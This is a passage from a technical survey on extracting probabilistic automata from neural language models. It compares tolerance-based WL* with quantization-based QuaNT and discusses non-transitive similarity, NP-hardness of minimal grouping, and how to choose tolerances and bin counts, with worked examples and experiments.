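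The order in which the learner processes prefixes also affects the result, because the learner drops any prefix that is t-equal to an existing row. Suppose t = 0.15 and three prefixes give a token probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. If the learner processes the 0.5 prefix first, it drops the other two and keeps one row, but if it processes the 0.4 prefix first, it drops only the 0.5 prefix and keeps two rows. In exact L*, the order can change the number of queries but not the result, because the target has only one smallest automaton. WL* processes the most likely prefix first, but a slight change in the target's probabilities can still reverse the order of two prefixes. Repeated runs can also differ, because the counterexamples come from random samples.

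Non-transitive comparisons also arise when a learner has to estimate probabilities from samples. *L\*-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Tappler et al., 2019) adapts L* to systems that respond to inputs with random outputs. Its sampling-based learner can only check whether two rows are compatible, and this relation is not transitive, so the learner ranks the prefixes and forms each class around a high-ranking representative. Compatibility becomes an equivalence relation as the number of samples grows without limit. More data does not help WL* in the same way, because its answers are already exact and the user sets a fixed tolerance.

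### Chains of small steps

Keeping DBSCAN's rough clusters as the final states would solve the transitivity problem, since being connected by a chain of t-equal rows is a transitive relation, but it could also merge very different rows. At t = 0.1, eleven rows in which a symbol has probability 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 would all become one state, although the symbol is impossible in the first row and certain in the last.

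Kiefer and Tang (2021), in *Approximate Bisimulation Minimisation*, prove that such chains cause the same damage in labelled Markov chains, which are systems whose states carry labels and pass to other states at random. Their closeness relation with threshold ε is not transitive either. For every n, they construct a system in which merging all the states connected by chains requires changing some state's transition probabilities by at least nε in total to make the merged states exactly equivalent.

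Merging even one pair of close states can also cause a large error in this setting. In one example, s₃ is close to both s₁ and s₂. Merging s₃ with s₂ gives an error of ε, but merging it with s₁ gives an error of at least 1/4 + ε, however small ε is. WL* has some protection against bad mergers because its clusters must be deterministic.

WL* breaks up the long chains when it splits clusters into cliques, but it sometimes makes more cliques than it needs. Suppose t = 0.1 and four rows in a cluster give the token a probabilities of 0.31, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.54. The spread is 0.23, so the learner cuts the range into three equal parts and gets {0.31}, {0.40, 0.45} and {0.54}. Two cliques, {0.31, 0.40} and {0.45, 0.54}, would have been enough.

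### A weaker limit on the number of columns

Non-transitivity is also why WL* has only a quadratic bound on the number of columns it adds. Weiss and colleagues note that a transitive relation would allow a linear bound. Each new column would then split at least one class of rows, and m rows can form at most m classes, so at most m − 1 columns could be added.

Most of the experiments limit the table to 5,000 rows. For that many rows, the linear bound would be 4,999 columns and the quadratic bound is 12,497,500. The proof does not show that any run comes near the quadratic bound. In practice, the experiments stop adding columns when the table has 100.

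### No single automaton to aim for

Exact L* has a definite goal, the quotient automaton, whose states are the classes of the target's congruence. Carrasco and colleagues show that this holds for any equivalence relation on distributions. If two language models give equivalent distributions after every string, they induce the same congruence and have the same quotient. A finite quotient also has the fewest states of any automaton equivalent to the target. Their proofs that the learner stops and returns a correct answer depend on these facts.

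A tolerance does not sort strings into classes, so there is no quotient, and two models within tolerance of each other can disagree about which strings are similar enough to merge. Carrasco and colleagues show this with two models over the single symbol *a*, at tolerance t = 0.15. One model always gives *a* the probability 0.5. The other gives it 0.4 after strings of certain special lengths and 0.6 after all others, so the two models never differ by more than 0.1.

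In the constant model, all strings have the same future, so they can all be merged. In the other model, whether two strings can be merged depends on the special lengths. Suppose these are 1, 3, 6, 10, 15 and so on, with each gap larger than the one before. The strings a and aaa both have special lengths, so the next symbol is an a with probability 0.4 after each. Appending two more a's to each gives strings of length 3, which is special, and 5, which is not. The probabilities of an a are then 0.4 and 0.6, which differ by more than the tolerance.

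The same argument separates any two strings of special length. If we append just enough a's to bring the shorter string to the next special length, the longer string does not reach its own next special length, because its gap is larger. The model therefore has infinitely many strings, no two of which can be merged, although it is within tolerance of a one-state model. Merging can thus fail to find a small model that exists, which will matter for when the learner stops.

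The three-state target at the start of this section has the same gap on a small scale. A single state that assigns probability 0.5 to the symbol a is within 0.1 of all three distributions, so one state is enough to stay within the tolerance. No clique partition produces this state, because the distributions with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6 cannot share a group. Requiring cliques ensures that a state is close to all its members, but it is stricter than necessary, since two distributions can differ by as much as 2t and still both lie within t of a third.

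*A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) describes a related trade-off in merging the states of Markov chains. One kind of merging guarantees that each state is within ε/2 of the merged state that replaces it. A looser kind guarantees only ε but can merge more states, which gives a smaller system.

### What the choice of grouping does not affect

The guarantee for prefixes in the table still holds, because WL* ends with deterministic cliques whatever grouping it starts from. Both versions of the hypothesis that differed over aaa are within tolerance of the target after every row.

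Outside the table, the two versions can differ from each other by more than the tolerance even where both are acceptable. After four a's, the version that settles down assigns probability 0.5 to another a, and the version with the cycle assigns 0.7. The target's probability is 0.6, which is within 0.1 of both. On longer strings, one version may differ from the target by more than the tolerance while the other stays within it.

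So the arbitrary choices affect the number of states and the connections between them, but not the agreement on the table's entries. This suits someone who wants a model that predicts well, but is less satisfying for someone who wants to know how many states the target "really" distinguishes, because another valid grouping might have given a different number.

### How hard is it to find the smallest grouping?

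If many groupings are valid, it is natural to prefer the smallest. Engineers faced a similar problem in the 1950s when they tried to reduce the number of states in switching circuits. A designer may leave some of a circuit's outputs unspecified because their values don't matter. Two states are compatible if their outputs agree wherever both are specified. A state with an unspecified output can therefore be compatible with a state that outputs 0 and with another that outputs 1, even though those two are incompatible with each other.

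*Minimization and Synthesis of the Tail in Sequential Compositions of Mealy Machines* (2021) points out that this relation need not be transitive, and treats minimisation as the problem of covering all the states with sets of mutually compatible ones. Paull and Unger (1959), in *Minimizing the Number of States in Incompletely Specified Sequential Switching Functions*, had already concluded that no simple extension of the methods for complete machines would solve this problem in general. Pfleeger (1973), in *State Reduction in Incompletely Specified Finite-State Machines*, explained why by showing that deciding whether an incompletely specified machine can be reduced to k states is NP-complete. A proposed solution is therefore quick to check, but an efficient way of finding one would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. By contrast, a machine with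 every output specified can be minimised efficiently, as *Effective Reductions of Mealy Machines* (2022) notes.

Pfleeger's result does not establish how hard it is to find the fewest cliques for WL*, because an open output is compatible with anything, whereas a probability is t-equal only to probabilities within t of it. The problem is easy with a single column of probabilities. Grouping the smallest entry with every entry within t of it, then repeating from the smallest entry left over, always gives the fewest cliques.

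The problem becomes hard with two independent columns. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters*, proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether r points can be placed in the plane so that every point in a given set is within ε of one of them in both coordinates. The proof turns a logical formula into a set of points that r points can cover exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

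Covering points in this way is the same problem as dividing them into t-equal cliques when ε = t/2. A clique fits inside a square of side t, whose centre is within t/2 of every point in the clique. Conversely, any two points within t/2 of the same centre are within t of each other.

Next-token distributions can reproduce the problem exactly. If the points are scaled so that both coordinates lie between 0 and 0.4, each point (x, y) can be turned into a distribution over four symbols and stopping, with probabilities x, y, 0.4 − x, 0.4 − y and 0.2. The largest difference between the probabilities in two such distributions equals the largest difference between the coordinates of their points. Determinism does not make the problem easy, because it constrains only prefixes that have extensions in the table, and with a large alphabet the table may contain only ε and its one-symbol extensions. Finding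 the smallest valid grouping for WL* is therefore NP-hard in general.

Kiefer and Tang proved that, for labelled Markov chains, it is NP-complete to decide whether changing each state's transition probabilities by at most ε can reduce the system to k states, even when k is fixed at 5. Their proof uses a state with many possible successors that all carry the same label. In a PDFA, each symbol leads from a given state to only one successor, so the proof does not directly apply.

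These results concern the worst case. Farrugia-Roberts cautions that the hard instances are pathological and that simple methods often do well on other NP-complete problems, such as k-means clustering. Kiefer and Tang repeatedly merge states that are close by a local measure instead of seeking the smallest result. Each round adds at most ε to the error, so the total error after i rounds is at most iε. On several slightly perturbed systems, their algorithms recovered the structure of the exact quotient.

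Another approach is to give the whole search to a solver, a general-purpose program for finding values that satisfy a set of constraints. *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* (Laumen, Snel and Vaandrager, 2026) does this for accept-or-reject automata when the answer to a membership query can also be "don't care". The solver searches for the smallest automaton that fits all the answers so far.

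A solver can also account for mergers that force other mergers. In one example, no string shows a conflict between two states p and q. But merging them gives the combined state two successors for the symbol b, which must then be merged too, and this second merger produces a conflict.

Laumen and colleagues tested their learner on 1,900 problems based on random automata with 4 to 23 states. It solved 1,805 within 200 seconds each, compared with 1,073 for an earlier learner based on L*. It solved every problem with up to 15 states but only 54 of the 95 with 23 states. On most problems, the solver took more than 95% of the running time. Laumen and colleagues suggest extending the method to weighted automata, since solvers can also handle constraints on real numbers.

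## Does sorting distributions into fixed classes solve the problem?

WL* has to choose between groupings because t-equality is not transitive. One remedy is to compare distributions by a transitive relation. *Towards Efficient Active Learning of PDFA* proposes fixing a set of classes before learning starts and treating two distributions as the same when they fall in the same class. This relation is transitive, so the classes determine how the rows of a table are grouped, and the learner needs no clustering.

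The 2022 paper used one kind of class. In 2023, Mayr and colleagues extended the method to any equivalence relation on distributions, and Carrasco and colleagues then worked out the theory behind it.

### Four ways to sort distributions

Quantization divides the interval from 0 to 1 into κ equal bins. Each bin includes its lower edge but not its upper edge, except the last, which includes both. Two distributions are equivalent when the probability of each symbol, and of stopping, falls in the same bin for both. If κ = 2 and the bins are numbered from 0, the distribution (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) becomes (0, 0, 1).

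The other three equivalences ignore the sizes of the probabilities. They count the end symbol as a symbol like any other.

- Two distributions have the same top r when their r most likely symbols are the same, in any order.
- They have the same ranking up to r when their r most likely symbols are the same and come in the same order.
- They have the same support when the same symbols have a probability above zero.

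A user can also require two of these equivalences at once, or define one for a particular task. For a model of DNA sequences, Mayr and colleagues compare distributions only by whether A and T together are at least as likely as C and G together.

They illustrate the choice with a PDFA over the symbols 0 and 1, whose five states have these distributions:

| State | Distribution over (0, 1, end) | Bins at κ = 2 | Full ranking | Top symbol |
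|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ | (7/16, 6/16, 3/16) | (0, 0, 0) | 0, 1, end | 0 |
| q₁ | (6/16, 7/16, 3/16) | (0, 0, 0) | 1, 0, end | 1 |
| q₂ | (6/16, 3/16, 7/16) | (0, 0, 0) | end, 0, 1 | end |
| q₃ | (4/16, 2/16, 10/16) | (0, 0, 1) | end, 0, 1 | end |
| q₄ | (2/16, 4/16, 10/16) | (0, 0, 1) | end, 1, 0 | end |

The symbol 1 takes the automaton from q₀ to q₁, from q₁ to q₂, and from either q₂ or q₃ to q₄, which it never leaves. The symbol 0 takes it from q₂ to q₃ and from q₃ back to q₂.

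Classing by full ranking merges q₂ and q₃, leaving four states. The two have the same ranking, a 0 only swaps them, and a 1 takes both to q₄, so no continuation distinguishes them. Classing by top symbol merges q₂, q₃ and q₄, leaving three states, because stopping is the most likely event in each and no symbol leads out of the group. Classing by equal support merges all five states into one.

Quantization with κ = 2 has only two classes here but keeps all five states. For example, q₀ and q₁ share a class, but reading 11 leads from q₀ to q₂ and from q₁ to q₄, which are in different classes. Fewer classes therefore do not always mean fewer states. A change of classes is guaranteed not to add states only if each new class is a union of old ones, as each top-symbol class is a union of ranking classes.

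The right equivalence depends on what the automaton is for. Mayr and colleagues describe a program that flags a system log as abnormal if some entry is not among the r symbols to which a language model gives the highest probability at that point. The program flags the same logs with any two models that have the same top r symbols after every string, so merging states under this equivalence loses nothing the program uses. Applied to the parity automaton, the same merging would lose the distinction between its two states. In both states a is the most likely symbol, b is second and stopping is least likely, so equivalence by ranking, top symbol or support reduces the automaton to a single state.

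### Why the classes determine one automaton

Once the classes are fixed, two prefixes u and v are equivalent when, for every continuation w, the distributions after uw and vw fall in the same class. This relation is a congruence, for the same reason as in exact L*.

Carrasco and colleagues show that appending a symbol also preserves similarity under a tolerance, which fails only at transitivity.

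The start state of the quotient automaton is the class of ε, and the symbol σ leads from the class of u to the class of uσ. Because the relation is a congruence, the choice of u within a class does not affect the next state.

No equivalent automaton is smaller. Suppose a PDFA's distribution after every string is in the same class as the target's, and two prefixes u and v lead to the same state of this PDFA. The PDFA then gives identical distributions after uw and vw for every string w, so the target's distributions after uw and vw are in the same class, and u and v are equivalent. Prefixes that are not equivalent must therefore lead to different states, so the PDFA has at least as many states as there are equivalence classes of prefixes.

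So a given target and a given equivalence have one quotient, whatever order the learner processes prefixes in and however its code breaks ties.

Each state of the quotient carries a class of distributions, so the quotient only partly determines the probabilities. To get a PDFA, the learner has to pick one distribution from each class. Every choice gives the same states and transitions, but *Analyzing Constrained LLM Through PDFA-Learning* (Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues, 2024) notes that different choices can give strings different probabilities. The paper adds that for quantization, rankings and top-r sets, an average of distributions from one class stays in that class. With these equivalences, a learner could label its states with weighted averages, as WL* does.

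"Smallest" also has a restricted meaning here, because the learner compares next-token distributions and not string probabilities. *Towards Efficient Active Learning of PDFA* describes two automata that generate only the strings ab, abab, ababab and so on. In the first, every a has probability 0.1 and every b has 0.2. The second gives the first a and b these same probabilities, but every later a has 0.2 and every later b has 0.1. Each ab contributes a factor of 0.02 in both automata, so they give every string the same probability. The second has more states, and the learner would keep them.

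### The table without clustering

Carrasco and colleagues' table-based learner uses the L* procedure from the first section, except that two rows count as equal when their distributions are in the same class in every column. As in exact L*, every repair to the table and every counterexample leads to at least one more group of equal rows, so the learner must stop if the quotient is finite.

Sorting distributions into classes easily handles the network trained on the parity automaton, for which exact L* could never build a hypothesis. At κ = 7, the network's slightly different distributions after ε, b and aa all fall in the bins (3, 2, 0), and its distribution after a falls in (4, 1, 0). If the network stays within 0.01 of the parity automaton after every string, no probability crosses a bin edge, and the quotient has exactly two states.

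### Sorting strings with a tree

A learner that uses a table must get an answer for every combination of row and column, although many of these answers are redundant. If two prefixes differ in their next-token distributions, the learner gains nothing by comparing them on longer suffixes. QuaNT, the algorithm in *Towards Efficient Active Learning of PDFA*, avoids these comparisons by keeping its answers in a classification tree, which Kearns and Vazirani introduced for accept-or-reject automata.

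Each leaf of the tree is a state, identified by an access string that leads to it. Each inner node holds a distinguishing suffix, which at the root is the empty string. Each branch below an inner node corresponds to a different class of distributions. To place a string, the learner starts at the root. At each inner node, it queries the string followed by the node's suffix and takes the branch for the class of the returned distribution. This process, called sifting, ends at a leaf, which is the known state the string appears to belong to. If a node has no branch for that class, the string belongs to a new state, and the learner adds a branch and a leaf for it.

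The 2022 paper illustrates this with a four-state PDFA over 0 and 1, with κ = 10. The states have access strings ε, 0, 1 and 10, and each distribution lists the probabilities of stopping, 0 and 1, in that order. The state for ε has the distribution (0, 0.5, 0.5), which falls in the bins (0, 5, 5). The other two distributions are (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), which fall in the bins (1, 6, 3) and (1, 3, 6). The states for 0 and 10 share one of these, and the state for 1 has the other.

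The root therefore has three branches. One ends at the leaf for ε and another at the leaf for 1. The third leads to an inner node with the suffix 1, which separates 0 from 10. Reading a 1 after 0 gives the shared distribution again, but reading a 1 after 10 gives the distribution of the state for 1.

To find where the symbol 1 leads from the state for 10, the learner sifts the string 101. The query at the root returns the distribution of the state for 1, so one query is enough. Finding where 1 leads from the state for 0 takes two queries. The distribution after 01 is the shared one, so the learner moves to the inner node and queries 011 to choose between the two leaves.

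The learner finds all the transitions of a hypothesis by sifting each access string followed by each symbol. If a sift adds a leaf, the learner restarts the construction with the larger tree.

A counterexample adds a state by splitting a leaf of the tree. For example, in the target from the first section that counts a's modulo three, remainders 0 and 1 share one distribution and remainder 2 has another. At κ = 7, the two distributions fall in different classes. The first hypothesis has one state. If the equivalence query returns aa, the first tree has a root with two leaves, ε and aa.

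Sifting a in this tree leads to the leaf ε, so the next hypothesis loops on a and never reaches its second state. It is still wrong about aa, which can come back as a counterexample. The learner now follows aa through the tree and the hypothesis side by side:

| Prefix of the counterexample | Leaf found by sifting | State of the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| a | ε | ε |
| aa | aa | ε |

The first disagreement comes after the second a. The prefixes ε and a share a leaf, but appending an a to each gives strings at different leaves, so the two prefixes cannot reach the same state. The learner replaces the leaf ε with an inner node with two leaves, ε and a. The new node's suffix is the symbol at which the disagreement appeared, followed by the suffix at the lowest node above both conflicting leaves. Here that node is the root, so the new suffix is a. The next hypothesis has three states and is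 correct.

The table learner added the same suffix as a column, so it had to fill in that column for every row. The tree learner queries the suffix only for strings that the root has not already sent to the leaf aa.

Mayr and colleagues generalised QuaNT to any equivalence, including one with infinitely many classes, by letting a node have any number of branches and creating each branch only when an answer requires it. *Analyzing Constrained LLM Through PDFA-Learning* calls this version QNT and adapts it to models that give some strings probability zero. To find counterexamples, QuaNT's equivalence query walks through the target and the hypothesis in parallel and compares every pair of states it reaches, so the target must be a PDFA. For neural networks, QNT instead tests a sample of strings.

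### Experiments on random automata

The 2022 paper tested QuaNT on random PDFAs, generated by building a random automaton of roughly the desired size n and then giving each state a random distribution. It compared QuaNT with a variant of WL* that the QuaNT team wrote for the comparison, not with the published version. This variant keeps a table with red and blue rows, compares the rows with a tolerance, and groups them by greedy clustering instead of DBSCAN.

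Both algorithms achieved perfect scores on every target, so the paper compares their running times. The main experiment used ten automata of each size n = 100, 200 and 300, over an alphabet of two symbols. Each algorithm ran ten times on each automaton, with κ = 1000 for QuaNT and the matching tolerance of 0.001 for the other algorithm. QuaNT was faster by a factor of about 0.2n, or about 60 for the largest automata.

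The rival algorithm also slowed down more as the alphabet grew from 2 to 32 symbols. When the experimenters varied κ from 10 to 3,000, changing the tolerance to match, both algorithms' running times levelled off at around κ = 500.

Only QuaNT was tested on the larger targets, which had about 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 states. The paper estimates that the rival would have needed almost a month at 5,000 states. This assumes that QuaNT's speedup keeps growing in proportion to n, reaching a factor of 1,000. The estimate therefore implies that QuaNT took less than 45 minutes.

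These targets favored the tree because nearly every state had its own class. At κ = 1000, three probabilities that add up to 1 can fall into about a million combinations of bins. The root therefore separated most states, and the trees were only one or two levels deep. To test harder cases, the experimenters also generated automata with about 300 states that shared a small number d of distributions, from 2 to 16. QuaNT was still faster for every value of d except 2.

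The exception arises because, with two distributions, an inner node can have only two branches, and both exist as soon as the learner creates the node. Sifting therefore never discovers a state, and every new leaf must come from a counterexample. A target with 300 states needs 299 counterexamples, each followed by a new hypothesis and equivalence query. When all the distributions differ, one counterexample can be enough to start the tree, and sifting then finds the remaining states.

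The experiments show that QuaNT is fast, but they do not show how much of the speed gain comes from fixed classes. QuaNT differed from the other algorithm in both its data structure and the way it compared distributions, and no run combined quantization with a table. The experiments also did not test the problem that tolerances were meant to solve, because the targets were exact PDFAs with finitely many distributions, on which a learner could have used plain equality. A trained network is a harder test for fixed classes because its small discrepancies can put nearly identical distributions in different classes.

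### Values near the edge of a bin

Weiss and colleagues had considered quantization in a 2019 footnote, remarking that it would be transitive but might be needlessly aggressive at the edges of the intervals. At κ = 10, for example, 0.3999 and 0.4001 are in different intervals, while 0.3001 and 0.3999 are in the same one.

The network trained on the parity automaton shows how much can depend on the position of the edges. At κ = 7 the learner finds its two states, but at κ = 10 it does not:

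| Prefix | Network's distribution over (a, b, end) | Bins at κ = 7 | Bins at κ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | (0.5003, 0.3996, 0.1001) | (3, 2, 0) | (5, 3, 1) |
| b | (0.5001, 0.3998, 0.1001) | (3, 2, 0) | (5, 3, 1) |
| aa | (0.4998, 0.4003, 0.0999) | (3, 2, 0) | (4, 4, 0) |

At κ = 10, the true distribution (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) falls in the bins (5, 4, 1), with each probability exactly on the lower edge of its bin. The probabilities must add up to 1, so any error in a network's estimate lowers at least one of them into a lower bin, and the network's bins no longer match the true ones. Better training does not help, just as it did not help with exact equality.

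The same is true of the four-state tree above, where every non-zero probability lies on an edge. The tree works because its target is a PDFA that returns exact values. *Towards Efficient Active Learning of PDFA* shows that quantization can leave a distribution's class unchanged after a small change in its values. Its example is an automaton with a state that continues or stops with probability 0.5 each, and it moves the two values in opposite directions by less than 0.1. At κ = 5, both values stay in the bin from 0.4 to 0.6, so the original and altered distributions share a class. At κ = 10, any such change, however small, would separate them.

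Moving the edges can leave other probabilities on an edge. With edges at 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on, the probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 would all lie in the middle of a bin. But the other state of the parity automaton has the distribution (0.7, 0.25, 0.05), so 0.25 and 0.05 would lie on edges.

Round numbers make these examples unusually bad. If a probability lies at a random position relative to the bins, two values that differ by δ fall on opposite sides of an edge with probability κδ, as long as δ is no larger than a bin. For δ = 0.0005, this is 0.5% at κ = 10 but 50% at κ = 1000, the value used in the main experiments on random automata. The risk also grows with the number of symbols and continuations, since two prefixes belong to different states if their probabilities for any symbol after any continuation fall on opposite sides of an edge.

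Users therefore have a reason to raise κ for more accurate probabilities and to keep it low for a smaller automaton. Mayr, Yovine and colleagues tried values from 10 to 100,000 in a competition on trained networks and mostly scored better with higher ones (*Results of Neural-Checker Toolbox in Taysir 2023 Competition*, 2023).

Equivalences based on order can also separate nearly identical distributions when two symbols are almost tied. For example, (0.451, 0.449, 0.1) and (0.449, 0.451, 0.1) have different top symbols. A ranking of the whole alphabet is especially fragile, because unlikely symbols often have nearly equal probabilities. These equivalences can also merge distributions that are far apart, such as (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) and (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), which have the same top symbol.

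### Bins compared with a tolerance

Quantization limits how far apart merged distributions can be. Two probabilities in the same bin differ by at most the bin's width, 1/κ. So if the learner returns an automaton equivalent to the target under κ bins, its probabilities are within 1/κ of the target's after every string. For a tolerance of 0.15, seven bins are enough, since 1/7 is about 0.143.

Two values within 1/κ of each other can still fall in different classes, as 0.49 and 0.51 do at κ = 2, where the classes meet at 0.5. An automaton that satisfies the tolerance may therefore not be equivalent to the target, and the smallest equivalent automaton may be larger than the tolerance requires.

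The three-state target from the previous section illustrates the drawback. Its states emit the symbol a with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and otherwise stop. The table lists the bins for a and for stopping.

| κ | State with 0.4 | State with 0.5 | State with 0.6 | States learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 3 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| 4 | (1, 2) | (2, 2) | (2, 1) | 3 |
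| 7 | (2, 4) | (3, 3) | (4, 2) | 3 |

With κ = 3, all three probabilities fall in the middle third of the interval, and the states merge. With κ = 7, enough to guarantee the tolerance of 0.15, Carrasco and colleagues find that all three states remain. The same is true of every larger κ. Yet a single state with probability 0.5 would meet the tolerance.

Clique partitions did slightly better on this target because one of them gave two states, which no number of bins does. Every set of bins narrower than the tolerance amounts to a clique partition, but it is chosen without looking at the target, so its edges may separate distributions that another partition would have put together.

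In the first rows of the table, two bins give three states, but three bins give only one. Raising κ is guaranteed to refine the classes only when the new value is a multiple of the old one. Otherwise the bin edges move, and distributions that were in different classes can end up in the same one. A higher κ therefore doesn't always give a larger, more accurate automaton.

The success at κ = 3 also depends on luck. Three bins guarantee only that the automaton is within 1/3 of the target. QuaNT labels a state with the distribution after its access string. The single state here has access string ε, so QuaNT would assign probability 0.4 to a, which is 0.2 away from the target's last state and outside the tolerance. A probability of 0.5 would meet the tolerance, but it lies in the same bin as 0.4, so the equivalence does not distinguish between them.

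*PDFA Distillation via String Probability Queries* also learns on a tree but returns to a threshold. Its learner builds a tree with one node for every prefix it has queried, then merges nodes to get an automaton. It allows a merge only if the probability of each string it has already queried in the affected part of the tree changes by no more than a threshold μ. When a node could merge with several others, the learner picks the merge with the smallest error. This rule has no fixed edges that could separate two nearly equal nodes, but the comparison is again not transitive, so the learner has to choose between merges as it goes.

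## How should the tolerance be chosen?

The user decides how coarsely the learner compares distributions, whether it uses a tolerance or bins. A tolerance that is too small separates prefixes that differ only because of the network's errors, and one that is too large merges prefixes with different distributions over continuations. If the network closely imitates some finite automaton, there may be a range of tolerances that avoids both problems and makes similarity between prefixes transitive.

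### Noise and gap

Suppose that a PDFA underlies the network and that every probability the network returns is within a noise η of the PDFA's. Suppose also that any two states of the PDFA differ by at least a gap γ in some column of the table.

If two prefixes reach the same state of the PDFA, the network's answers for both lie within η of the same number in every column, so they differ by at most 2η. If two prefixes reach different states, the PDFA's probabilities differ by at least γ in some column. The noise can move each answer toward the other by at most η, so the network's answers still differ by at least γ − 2η. With any tolerance in the range

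2η ≤ t < γ − 2η,

two rows are therefore t-equal exactly when their prefixes reach the same state. Reaching the same state is a transitive relation, so t-equality is transitive on these rows too. DBSCAN's rough clusters are then the states themselves, the later splits change nothing, and ties have no effect on the grouping.

The range exists only if γ is greater than 4η. Its midpoint is γ/2 regardless of the noise, so a user who knew the gap γ could set t to γ/2, which works whenever the range exists.

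The two states of the parity automaton differ by 0.2 in the probability of a. If a network's probabilities stay within 0.01 of the automaton's, any tolerance from 0.02 up to, but not including, 0.18 is safe.

| Tolerance | What happens to the rows |
|---|---|
| below 0.02 | rows of the same state may fail to match, which can create extra states |
| from 0.02 to just under 0.18 | rows match exactly when they belong to the same state |
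| from 0.18 to just under 0.22 | some rows of different states may match |
| 0.22 or more | all rows match, which leaves one state |

When the tolerance t is between 0.18 and 0.22, closeness may again fail to be transitive. Suppose the network gives `a` probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 after two prefixes that reach "even", and 0.69 after one that reaches "odd". At t = 0.19, the row with 0.51 matches both of the others, but they don't match each other. If the noise grows to 0.05, the lower and upper limits on a safe tolerance are both 0.1, and no tolerance is safe.

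The earlier examples of non-transitivity used tolerances outside the range. In the target whose states emit a with probability 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6, the gap is 0.1 and the tolerance was 0.15. With exact answers, any tolerance below 0.1 would have kept the three states apart. A user may still prefer 0.15 to get a smaller automaton, but some of the grouping will then be arbitrary.

The derivation assumes that the table already has the columns that reveal the gap. In the target that counts a's modulo three, remainders 0 and 1 have the same next-token distribution, and their difference of 0.2 appears only in the column aa. The learner needs a counterexample to find that column, and a tolerance in the safe range makes the equivalence query reliable. Suppose that any two different next-token distributions in the PDFA differ by at least γ in some entry. Each state of the hypothesis then averages answers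 that are all within η of one true distribution. On a given string, the hypothesis differs from the network by at most 2η if it reaches a state with the right distribution and by at least γ − 2η if it reaches one with the wrong distribution, so the string is a counterexample only in the second case.

### Looking for the range

For most networks, nobody knows the noise or the gap. In their first experiments, Weiss and colleagues set t to 1 divided by the size of the alphabet. They reasoned that the uniform distribution is the fairest guess without any data, so the probability it gives each symbol might also be a reasonable threshold for a significant difference. This rule gives 0.25 for four symbols and 0.00002 for 50,000 tokens, regardless of how accurate the network is or how much the states differ.

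They later found that t = 0.1 often separated states well even with larger alphabets. They generally advise starting with a large tolerance and reducing it if the learner reaches equivalence too quickly. Starting with a large tolerance takes little computation because the table stays small, but the user has to judge what counts as "too quickly".

The derivation suggests that a more definite sign of a safe tolerance is that the number of states should stay constant as t falls, because the states are the same throughout the safe range. For the network in the table above, the learner should find two states at 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05.

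There can be more than one such plateau. Suppose a target returns exact answers and has four states that emit a with probabilities 0.2, 0.25, 0.7 and 0.75. Tolerances from 0.05 to just under 0.45 group the states into two pairs, and smaller tolerances keep all four apart. If the transitions respect the pairs, the two-state automaton is a legitimate coarse description of the target, and the choice depends on whether differences of 0.05 matter to the user.

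Another check is to compute the largest difference between each pair of rows before grouping them. If none of these differences lies strictly between a and b, and b is more than twice a, then t-equality is transitive on the rows for any t with a ≤ t < b. Two rows that match a third are each within a of it, so they differ by at most 2a. This is less than b, and no difference lies between a and b, so they differ by at most a. Without such a gap, the grouping may depend on arbitrary choices.

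### One state or 152

A tolerance of t = 0.1 worked except on SPiCe 1, a dataset with a 20-symbol alphabet from the Sequence Prediction Challenge, a next-symbol prediction competition. Weiss and colleagues trained a recurrent network on this dataset and extracted an automaton from the network twice. They measured the word error rate, the share of positions at which the automaton and the network disagree about the most likely next symbol.

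| Tolerance | Both probability thresholds | States | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.376 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 152 | 0.093 |

At t = 0.1, the learner accepted a one-state automaton because its samples contained no prefix after which the network's next-token distribution differed from the state's by more than 0.1. Such an automaton has the same most likely symbol at every position, but the network's most likely symbol was different at 37.6% of positions.

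A tolerance of t is guaranteed to preserve the most likely symbol only if that symbol's probability exceeds the second most likely symbol's by more than 2t, because the first can fall by t while the second rises by t. At t = 0.1 the gap must exceed 0.2, which is hard to meet when the probability is spread over 20 symbols.

The better result used t = 0.05, the value the original rule gives for 20 symbols. That run also set two probability thresholds to zero, so it does not isolate the effect of the tolerance. One is the threshold for separating suffixes, and the other stops the learner from adding a prefix as a row if its last symbol was too unlikely. Without these thresholds, the learner could create states for rare events that it had ignored in the run at t = 0.1.

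The thresholds probably don't explain why that run found only one state, since its equivalence query did not use them and still found no counterexample. But they may account for some of the 152 states and some of the improvement. The run at t = 0.05 also ended without passing an equivalence query, so a longer run might have produced a number of states other than 152.

### Choosing the number of bins

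To stay within a tolerance of t when using quantization, a user can set κ to at least 1/t. If 1/κ is also smaller than γ − 2η, rows from different states always differ in at least one bin.

No general rule of this kind protects against noise, because the true probabilities may lie near the edges of the bins. In the parity automaton, t = 0.1 works for any noise below 0.05. Three bins work for noise below 0.033, since the probability closest to an edge is 0.7, which is 0.033 from the edge at 2/3. Seven bins work only for noise below 0.014, and ten bins fail with any noise. Of these bin counts, three tolerates the most noise here, even though its bins are too wide to guarantee that states with a gap of 0.2 stay separate.

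A fine comparison does less harm when the target returns exact answers. This may explain why the running times in *Towards Efficient Active Learning of PDFA* levelled off at around κ = 500 on automata with about 300 states. If 300 distributions over three outcomes are spread evenly, the closest two should differ by about 0.002, or 1/500, so a comparison finer than that has few distributions left to separate.

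When an automaton is extracted from a trained network in limited time, a finer comparison can make it less accurate. Mayr and colleagues trained a recurrent network on 4,800 normal logs from the Hadoop file system, with 30 possible symbols including the end symbol. They stopped each extraction after 10,000 seconds and tested the automaton on 1,000 logs. With κ = 3, the automaton had 660 states and an error of 0.03. Larger values of κ, which make the comparison finer, gave 3,014 states and an error of 0.80 at κ = 5, and 7,289 states and an error of 0.62 at κ = 10. At κ = 10, the learner was still adding states when time ran out and had made only one equivalence query, compared with 326 at κ = 3.

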